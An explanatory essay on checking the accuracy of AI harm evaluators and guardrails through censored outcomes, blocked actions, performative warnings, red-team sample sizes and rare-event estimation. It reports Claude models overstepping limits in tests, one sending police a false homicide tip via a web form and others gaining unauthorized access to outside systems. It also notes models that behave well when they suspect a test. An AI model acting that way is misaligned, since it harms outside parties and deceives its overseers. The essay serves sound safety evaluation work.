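AI forecasters now have a strong record on ordinary questions that leakage can't explain. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus tournament on events that had not yet happened, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are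 about what will happen if something else does. A harm evaluator has to answer this kind of question about a script.

The institute has also studied whether short-run accuracy helps to identify who is right about the long run. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-term questions. They forecast both events over the next few years and catastrophes by 2100, and the tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

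By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and the various estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, that might have been a reason to favor their side.

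The study compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about extinction, because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. It therefore leaves open whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. Two forecasters with equally good records may hold opposite views, and one may still turn out to be far more accurate. The result does imply that neither pessimists nor optimists can cite a better record on these questions to support their view. That conclusion is tentative, because 38 questions measure individual skill imprecisely, which pushes correlations toward zero.

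The questions also tested foresight unevenly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. An evaluator could score well on such questions without being able to recognize the start of a catastrophe.

On four questions about AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. But the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they expected more change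 in general.

More direct evidence on AI forecasters shows that, in some settings, success at short range goes with failure at long range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the first weeks of 1,339 measles outbreaks in American states from 1928 to 1962 and asked for a range of likely later case numbers. Models that were more capable on general tests gave better forecasts two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Twenty weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.41, so the more capable models tended to do worse. They had raised the top of their range to match the accelerating growth, but the outbreaks then peaked and declined.

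The reversal appeared in series that grow faster and faster and may then break. In simulated data with steady growth and the same kind of crash, the more capable models stayed ahead. In a strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that the more capable models did worse at long range when predicting an amount, but better when predicting yes or no. A harm evaluator usually gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, so it might not have this problem. But if the shop also wanted to know how many records a spreading fault would corrupt, the evaluator that scored best at one week could be the wrong choice for one year.

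Human forecasts also tend to get less accurate as the horizon lengthens. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which about 38% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, compared with 14% at longer ones. It is therefore safest to validate an evaluator at the horizon people will rely on. The shop can do this for one-year predictions with scripts that are more than a year old. No such cases exist for catastrophes by 2100, though chains of shorter forecasts might cover part of that period. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use it to test whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

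## Outcomes that are late, blocked or changed by the prediction

Live scoring and backtests both need an outcome for every prediction, but many predictions don't get one in time, or ever. The harm may not have appeared yet, a guardrail may have blocked the action, or the warning may have changed what happened next. Outcomes are rarely missing at random, so scoring only the predictions with recorded outcomes can lead to the wrong conclusion, even when there are many of them.

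### Cases that are still open

Suppose the online shop's agent runs 1,000 scripts at the start of each quarter, and harm counts if it appears within a year of the run. Some faults surface slowly, such as a wrong address for a customer who orders only at Christmas. At the end of the year, 100 of the 4,000 scripts have caused harm, but only the first 1,000 have been observed for a full year. Most of the others could still cause harm that counts. Statisticians call such cases censored, because observation ends before the outcome is known.

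In this example, ten of every 1,000 scripts cause harm in each quarter after they run, so the true one-year rate is 4%. If the shop records every open case as 0, the rate appears to be 100 in 4,000, or 2.5%. An evaluator that correctly gives every script a 4% risk then has a Brier score of 0.0246, slightly worse than the 0.0244 for one that gives every script 2.5%. With complete outcomes, the 4% evaluator would score better, at 0.0384 compared with 0.0386. The differences are tiny, but a developer who tuned the evaluator to the early labels would make it understate the risk by more than a third.

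Leaving out the open cases is worse because, as in a backtest on recent scripts, only harms can be recorded before the year is up. The record would contain 100 harms and 960 harmless scripts, so the harm rate would appear to be 9.4%.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the time until death or failure, counts each case for as long as it was observed.

| Quarter after the script ran | Scripts under observation, no harm yet | Harms in the quarter | Share harmed | Probability of no harm so far |
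|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.00% | 99% |
| 2 | 2,970 | 30 | 1.01% | 98% |
| 3 | 1,960 | 20 | 1.02% | 97% |
| 4 | 970 | 10 | 1.03% | 96% |

The newest 1,000 scripts count only in the first row, and the oldest count in all four. Each figure in the last column is the figure above it multiplied by the share of scripts in its own row that went the quarter without harm. In the second row, for example, 0.99 × (1 − 30/2,970) = 0.98. The final figure, known as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is a 96% chance of no harm over four quarters, which gives the correct harm rate of 4%.

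To score individual predictions, the shop can weight the cases whose outcomes it knows. A harm that takes three quarters to appear could have shown up by now in only two of the four batches, so each such harm counts twice. Harms that appear in the first, second, third and fourth quarters get weights of 1, 4/3, 2 and 4, which brings the 100 harms to a weighted total of 160. The 960 harmless scripts each count four times, for a total of 3,840. With these weights, the 4% evaluator gets the same Brier score it would get if all the outcomes were known.

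Both calculations assume that new scripts are as risky as old ones. If the shop upgraded its agent in July, the first batch is a poor guide to how the newer scripts will do in their fourth quarter. The calculations also fail if observation ends for a reason related to the harm, for example if customers whose parcels went astray close their accounts. The data don't cover the second year after a script runs.

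### Harms that nobody has noticed

A harm may also have already happened and be recorded in a log. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had the police department's tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not rule out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

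Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

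A prediction of harm within 30 days would have been labeled 0 on August 17. Survival analysis would not have helped, because no outcome was still pending. The tip had reached the police website on the first night, but no one had searched the logs.

The label is still open to dispute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, while the police spoke of real victims and grieving families. The label is 1 if the harm event is defined as the model giving false information to an authority, but 0 if it is defined as investigators losing time on a false lead.

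A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and that Anthropic identified only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no other incident of similar severity.

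A 0 in the record therefore means that a particular search had found no harm by a particular date. The shop should store the search and the date with the label, and change the label if it finds harm later. It can also correct its counts for slow discovery. If it had found 60% of the harms it eventually discovered in past years by day 30, 12 known harms on day 30 suggest a total of about 20. The true number is probably higher, because the past figures also omit harms that nobody ever discovered.

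### Blocked actions

If a guardrail hides the outcomes of the actions it blocks, the remaining outcomes are selective labels, meaning that they are seen only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied the problem under that name in 2017. Bail is a standard example, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) also uses. A court can find out whether a defendant will reoffend before trial only if the judge releases him.

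Suppose the shop's evaluator rates 9,000 scripts at 1% and 1,000 at 30%, and the guardrail blocks everything above 10%. The true rate among the 1,000 blocked scripts might be 30%, or it might be only 2%.

| | True rate 30% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harms among the 9,000 scripts that ran | 90 | 90 |
| Brier score on the scripts that ran | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Harms that the guardrail prevented | 300 | 20 |
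| Harmless scripts that it blocked | 700 | 980 |

The shop can fill in only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. Another year of such records would not help, because they would also lack outcomes for the blocked scripts.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, which uses the differences between human decision-makers. Suppose the shop assigned requests at random to two engineers, one of whom approved 95% and the other 80%. The lenient engineer would approve many scripts of a kind that the strict one blocks, and the shop would see how those turned out. It still wouldn't learn what would have happened with the scripts that both engineers block. An automatic guardrail applies the same rule to every request, so the shop has to create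 the variation itself.

### Letting a random share through

The simplest way is to run some of the blocked scripts at random. Each gets a 10% chance of running, either for real if the possible harm is tolerable or otherwise in a sandbox, such as a copy of the database. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 blocked scripts run and 12 do damage. Each of the 100 represents ten blocked scripts, so about 120 of the 1,000 would have done damage. That is 12%, so the evaluator's 30% was much too high.

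The same weighting works for scores. If π is the probability that the shop would observe the outcome of a case, that case receives the weight 1/π:

weighted Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²/π

The sum runs over the observed cases, and n counts all cases, including blocked ones. Scripts the guardrail approved have π = 1, and blocked scripts have π = 0.1. The weighted score is 0.0227, more than twice the 0.0099 that the shop calculates from approved scripts alone. If the evaluator had rated the risky group at 12% instead of 30%, its weighted score would have been 0.0195.

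The weights also multiply the effect of chance. With 12 harms in 100 scripts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 20%, so the blocked scripts could have caused about 64 to 200 harms. This is enough to reject a rate of 30% but not to choose between 8% and 18%. A lottery that admitted only 1% of the scripts would have produced ten outcomes, each with a weight of 100.

The probabilities can differ from script to script, as long as the shop records them and none is zero. It might admit 20% of the scripts that could do only minor damage, giving each a weight of 5, and 1% of the others, giving each a weight of 100. But if it always blocks scripts that touch payment data, weighting can't correct for their missing outcomes.

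A sandbox must also match the state in which the script would have run. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two agents that worked one after the other in a shared workspace. When they tested the second agent in a clean workspace, its rate of harm was 0.178, compared with 0.115 in the real sequence. When they started it from a saved copy of the workspace the first agent had left, the rate was 0.118 to 0.119. For the shop, the equivalent of a clean workspace would be a test database without Monday morning's half-finished orders.

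### Reporting a range

Even if the shop lets none of the 1,000 blocked scripts through, it can still calculate a range from its records. If every script had run, the overall harm rate would have been between 0.9%, if none of the blocked scripts did harm, and 10.9%, if all of them did.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a range of this kind for command-line agents, defining harm as breaking a written policy in a sandbox. They wanted to know the effect of a "retry gate", which refuses a risky command and lets the agent try something else. Their logs came from a system that had run every command, so the logs contained no examples of what an agent does after a refusal.

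The researchers replayed each logged episode up to the first command that the new gate would refuse. If there was no such command, they used the logged outcome. If the agent had done harm before that point, they counted the episode as harmful. The outcomes of the remaining episodes, about 40% of the total, were unknown. The probability of harm under the new gate was therefore between 0.023, if none of these episodes ended in harm, and 0.422, if all of them did.

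The researchers narrowed this range with new runs, which they needed only for the open episodes. They restored each sandbox from a copy saved just before the refused command, issued the refusal and let the agent continue. The resulting estimate of the probability of harm was 0.029, compared with 0.030 when they ran the gate live. These figures imply that fewer than 2% of the open episodes ended in harm, so the upper end of the original range was far too high.

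In another setting, Zhao and colleagues said in advance that they would approve a gate only if its probability of harm was at most 0.25 and the agent still completed enough of its tasks.

| | Log alone | After the new runs | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| Gate 2 | 0.100 to 0.451 | 0.158 | 0.165 |

Both ranges from the log include 0.25, so the log was not enough to decide either case. The new runs led to the same decisions as testing both gates live, rejecting gate 1 and approving gate 2, with 15% as many calls to the agent. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode ignores the harm that agents do on their next attempt. It gives 0.2445 for gate 1, which is just low enough that the gate would have been wrongly approved.

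Better logs can narrow a range without any new runs. For a gate that ends the episode instead of allowing a retry, the main unknown is whether the harm came before or after the stop. With the timing of harm in the log, Zhao and colleagues could certify that one such gate kept the probability of harm to at most 0.064, compared with 0.159 without it.

The new runs worked because a computer can restore files exactly. In all four settings where the researchers compared the new runs with live gates, the live rate was slightly higher. A wrong email can't be taken back once a customer has read it, so the range may have to stay wide for actions that reach the outside world.

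### Assumptions about the hidden cases

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that the hidden cases are not too different from the observed ones. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, expresses this as a limit, Γ, on the ratio between the odds of harm in hidden cases and in observed cases with the same recorded features. If Γ is 1, the two groups have the same risk. If p is the observed rate, the hidden rate lies between

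p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

Suppose engineers chose which 100 of the 1,000 blocked scripts to run, instead of drawing them by lottery, and 12 did harm. The engineers probably picked the ones that looked safest, so the other 900 may be riskier. With Γ = 3, the harm rate is between 4.3% and 29.0% among the 900, and between 5.1% and 27.3% for the whole group. This rules out the evaluator's 30%. With Γ = 4, the upper limit for the group rises to 33%, so 30% is possible again. The shop cannot tell from the records which value of Γ is right, so it has to defend its choice on other grounds and should report the result for several values.

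The method also requires observed outcomes for some cases of every kind. A guardrail that blocks every script above a fixed threshold leaves no observed outcomes above it, so the shop would still have to let some of those scripts run.

Mansouri is mainly concerned with the evaluator's largest errors, which may be concentrated among the hidden cases. He measures them with the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Historical records may not even show which of two evaluators does better on this measure. In his simplest example, the outcome is known for a quarter of the cases, and half of those are positive. If positive means harmful, an evaluator that always predicts harm and one that never does are each wrong on half of the known cases. If all the hidden cases are harmless, the evaluator that never predicts harm has an average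 loss of 0.25 over the worst half of all cases, and the other has a loss of 1. If all the hidden cases are harmful, the figures are reversed.

The checker then has to choose which hidden outcomes to recover. Mansouri ranks them by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it would change the largest losses, divided by the cost of finding out. He tested this on loans whose repayment outcomes he knew but hid from the method. Recovering the top-ranked 16% or so of hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about the largest losses, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. In his setting, the hidden outcomes already exist somewhere, such as in another hospital's files. A blocked script has no outcome until somebody runs it in a sandbox, but the shop could still use the ranking to decide which scripts to run first.

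### Warnings that change the outcome

Even if the guardrail blocks nothing, people may react to a prediction. Suppose the evaluator rates 100 scripts at 40%, and 40 of them would do harm as written. The engineers see the warnings, make extra backups and rewrite the riskiest lines, and only 10 scripts do harm. The 40% rating was right for the original scripts, but it gets a worse Brier score (0.18) than a rating of 10% would have (0.09).

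Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, which Valdrighi and colleagues build on, the distribution of cases and outcomes depends on which model is in use. The model that best fits last year's data can therefore be a poor fit to the data its own deployment produces.

Retraining may not restore accuracy at once. Suppose the engineers take more care when the warning is higher, so that a warning of p leads to a harm rate of 40% − 0.75p. A warning of 40% then leads to a rate of 10%. If the developer retrains the evaluator to predict 10%, the engineers relax and the rate rises to 32.5%. The next retraining lowers it to 15.6%, and the swings keep shrinking as the warning and the harm rate converge on 22.9%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the data that the model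 produces gives the same model. The swings shrink because changing the warning by one point changes the harm rate by only 0.75 points. If it changed the rate by more than one point, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem similarly requires people's reaction to the model to be weak enough relative to the curvature of its loss function.

At the stable point the evaluator is calibrated, but an engineer could easily mistake its 22.9% for the risk of running the script without precautions, which is still 40%.

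### Harm if the action proceeds, and harm overall

With a guardrail, there may be no stable point. For example, a script might have a 40% chance of doing harm if it runs, and the guardrail might block any script with a predicted risk above 10%. Suppose the evaluator tries to predict what will actually happen. If it returns more than 10%, the guardrail blocks the script and the script does no harm. If it returns 10% or less, the script runs and the risk is 40%. No prediction is correct, and retraining would make the evaluator alternate between 0 and 40%.

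A guardrail therefore needs the probability of harm if the action proceeds. The overall probability, which takes into account the guardrail and everyone's precautions, is useful for other purposes.

| | Harm if the script runs as written | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Deciding whether to run it | Planning, such as how many engineers to keep on call |
| Value for the script above, once blocked | 40% | 0% |
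| Cases that can test it | Scripts that ran unchanged, weighted for those that did not | All scripts, with the guardrail in place |

The shop has to record which of the two it asked for, because an outcome that confirms one may not be evidence about the other. If an engineer adds a backup step after a warning, the outcome belongs to the revised script, which should have its own prediction. The original script then has no label, and the shop can treat it like a blocked one.

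Where the harm is tolerable, the shop can also withhold a random share of the warnings. Suppose harm follows 40% of the scripts whose warnings were withheld and 10% of those whose warnings reached the engineers. The 40% can be compared with the evaluator's predictions, and the 30-point difference estimates the effect of the warnings. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that putting a prediction tool into use is a change of policy, and that anyone evaluating such a tool should measure its effect on decisions and outcomes as well as its accuracy. In one experiment they cite, a random selection of caseworkers received access to a tool that recommended programs for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even perfect recommendations would have changed little.

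The effect of a risk assessment is hard to isolate without randomization. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state replaced judges' discretion with an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. They warn that risk assessments are often introduced alongside wider reforms of prosecution, which could account for part of such a fall.

AI agents may react as well. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on 181 of 400 tasks, more than they had predicted by replaying the earlier logs.

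### Predictions that bring about the harm

A pessimistic prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Doctors often have to judge whether a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest will recover. If they expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death doesn't confirm the prediction, because a patient who could have recovered would also have died without life support.

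Of the 2,497 patients in Shen and colleagues' study, 1,429 (57%) had no usable outcome because doctors had limited treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, had intervened. Counting all of them as failed recoveries would mostly train a model to predict when doctors limit treatment. Shen and colleagues instead predict the probability of recovery if treatment continues. For each patient without a usable outcome, three to five experts read a case summary and estimated this probability. The researchers then scored their models separately on the two groups, using real outcomes where they were usable and agreement with the experts where they were not.

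Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could differ a great deal in their Brier scores and in the probabilities they gave patients whose outcomes were unknown. When the researchers' own model agreed more closely with the experts, it was generally less accurate on the known outcomes. A conventional test would not have revealed this trade-off, because it uses only the known outcomes. But agreement with experts is weaker evidence than an outcome, because the experts belong to the profession whose pessimism may be at issue. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as informed beliefs, not as the truth.

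### Retraining on what got through

Selective labels and performative effects often occur together. For example, a lender's model affects how applicants behave, and the lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues (October 2026) show that retraining on the accepted cases alone can then produce a model arbitrarily far from the stable one that complete data would give.

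Their proof uses an example in which nobody reacts to the model. There are two types of applicant, and everybody would repay. The lender accepts only the less common type, 10% of the total, all of whom repay. Its model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the accepted type and lowers it for the other. Each retraining on the accepted loans raises this number as far as the rules allow. The predicted chance that the other 90% would default therefore keeps rising, although all of them would have repaid. A harm evaluator could go wrong in the same way about blocked scripts.

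Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy keeps the rejected cases in the training data. For each one, somebody supplies a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment, and training uses roughly the worst loss compatible with those limits. For a common type of model, the distance between the result of one such retraining and the result with complete data is at most a constant times

the average, over all cases, of (upper limit − lower limit), counting observed cases as zero

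If the shop blocks 10% of its scripts and knows nothing about them, the limits for each blocked script are 0 and 1, and the gap between the limits averages 0.10 over all scripts. If the shop has learned from a lottery that blocked scripts do harm between 6% and 20% of the time, and the same limits hold for each kind of script, the average gap falls to 0.014. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. It guarantees that a repeatedly retrained model stays within a certain distance of the stable one, but not that the model will settle down. The guarantee does not hold if the true probabilities lie outside the limits.

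## Rare harms and clean records

Suppose each script that the online shop's agent runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing customer records. At 2,000 scripts a month, the shop has an 18% chance each month of at least one loss, so it needs to know whether an evaluator that estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 per script is right. But most months will pass without a loss. Even if the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per script, about one month in seven would still be harmless. A checker therefore has to work out how much evidence a clean record provides.

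### The rule of three

If harm has probability p in each of n independent cases, the probability of no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A checker can reject every value of p that makes a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the probability of harm after n cases without harm is therefore about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

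After 1,000 harmless scripts, the limit is 0.3%. The shop would need 30,000 harmless scripts, which would take 15 months, to lower it to 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing at least one harm would have been more than 95%. The limit is not an estimate of the rate, and it does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower, since that also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand. It applies only to scripts that the guardrail let through.

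Comparing two evaluators is just as slow. Suppose one estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm for every script and the other estimates 1 in 10,000. The probability of 1,000 harmless scripts is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if the first is right and 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) if the second is right, so that record favors the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. The shop would need about 3,300 harmless scripts to reach 20 to 1, and a single harm among the first 1,000 would favor the higher estimate by 4 to 1. If the estimates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, 1,000 harmless scripts would favor the lower one by 1.01 to 1.

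A better scoring rule would not help. The difference between the evaluators' total logarithmic scores is 0.90, which is just the natural logarithm of that 2.5 to 1 ratio.

### What a red-team test can prove

In a red-team test, testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts such a test needs before a clean result is worth much. The calculation compares a harm rate p with a safer rate rp, where r might be one half. Let τ be the factor by which a clean result should multiply the odds that the rate is p, so that τ = 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. The number of prompts must then be at least

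n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. That is enough to shift the odds tenfold between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, which takes 458 prompts with no harmful responses. A clean result on all 520 favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a model with the higher rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

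| Prompts needed, all without harm | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a model with this rate to pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| To favor half this rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| To favor half this rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the sample sizes in the last row. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every entry in the 1% column but for none in the other two columns.

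Kaur also reports that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harm. Both results favor the lower of the two rates, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harms in 520 prompts. With 520 prompts, one harm favors the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%.

All these numbers depend on the prompts being independent, but test sets often contain many variations on one template, which a model tends to pass or fail together. If prompts come in groups of m and results in the same group have correlation ρ, the test is equivalent to roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent prompts. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those tested.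 Kaur found that AdvBench and another common test set were clearly different from a sample of 9,089 ordinary user requests, although the two test sets may be closer to what real attackers write.

Better testing can help more than adding prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the result favors "acceptable" by 9 to 1. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign finds apparent harm in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing favors "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1. Testers therefore need to know both rates, and they can measure the rate for dangerous models by running the campaign on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

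### Harm that takes several steps

Some harms require an agent to succeed at a series of steps. To leak the customer database, the shop's agent might have to find a password, log in, copy the table and send it out. A full leak may be too rare to observe, but a tester can set up the situation at the start of each step and see whether the agent gets past it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such an audit proves if the agent fails every time.

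The answer depends on what a failure erases. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, it can retry each step until it succeeds. Let B be the total number of attempts at individual steps, k the number of steps and pᵢ the probability of success at step i. The main theorem bounds the probability that the agent completes the whole task:

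- If failures erase all progress, it is at most (B − k + 1) × p₁ × … × p_k.
- If the agent keeps all its progress, it is at most [B! / (k!(B − k)!)] × p₁ × … × p_k.

The factor in front is the number of places in the sequence of attempts where the decisive successes could occur. With full erasure, for example, the final run of k successes can end at any of B − k + 1 attempts. The theorem also covers tasks where checkpoints save progress after only some steps.

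Suppose the audit runs each of the four steps ten times and every run fails. At 97.5% confidence, ten failures at one step are consistent with a success rate as high as 31%. But if all four rates were that high, forty failures would be almost impossible. Among rates that give forty failures at least a 2.5% chance, the product is largest when all four are equal, and (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 8.8%. The product is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006.

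If failures erase all progress, forty failures are enough to keep the probability of a leak below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer search for the exact worst case raises that to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, forty failures cover only 10 attempts. The gap grows with the number of attempts. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the audit would need about 1,200 failures if they erase all progress and 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

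The certificate also requires what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption: at every step, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success in real use must be no higher than in the audit. The audit does not test this, and it is not enough for the average success rate to stay the same. Suppose that 8.8% of the time the agent has an administrator's password that gets it through all four steps, and otherwise it always fails. Testing each step separately would show a success rate of 8.8%, but the chance of a leak in four attempts would be 8.8% instead of 0.006%.

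The certificate also fails if the agent can skip a step or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### Estimating harm that nobody has observed

Another approach is to calculate a rare output's probability from the model itself. This works only if a program can recognize the harm in the output, so it could cover a script that deletes a table but not the deletion's effect on customers. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why one might estimate the probability without finding a harmful example. Harmful inputs may be too rare for any search to find, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspects a test.

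The Center proposes to describe the typical pattern of activity in each layer of the network and calculate how often that pattern would lead to harm. For instance, if harm requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The calculation doesn't require anyone to observe the event, but it assumes that the features are independent. If they all respond to the same unusual input, the true probability could be as high as 1%.

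The main alternative is importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose the agent deletes a table in 1 of 100,000 scripts, and a modified copy of the agent does so in 1 of 10. Each deletion by the copy gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. If 100 of 1,000 scripts by the copy delete the table, the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, the original agent's rate.

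The tester calculates the weight of each script from the probabilities that the two versions assign to it. The estimate can be far off if the copy rarely causes harm in one of the ways the original does. Suppose the original agent also overwrites the table in 2 in 100,000 scripts, but the copy does so in only 1 in a million. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no such script, and the estimate would be a third of the true total. If the sample did include one, its weight would be 20 and the estimate would jump to about 2%.

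Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on small language models. Each method estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular one, given random input such as fragments of code or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton used about 4 billion runs to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000. Importance sampling did best, followed by the methods based on internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, because the Brier score would hardly distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion.

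Before scoring, however, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Among the methods based on internal activity, Parulekar and Liu's new method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The older one did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

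Later work has extended importance sampling to whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make them more likely to answer harmful requests. They could then estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, where ordinary testing would need 10 to 20 times as many. Testing each question only once can miss such rare answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions on a single try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

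Their estimates also varied greatly with wording. For one question, the model Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, but a 0.15% chance for the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to what users will see.

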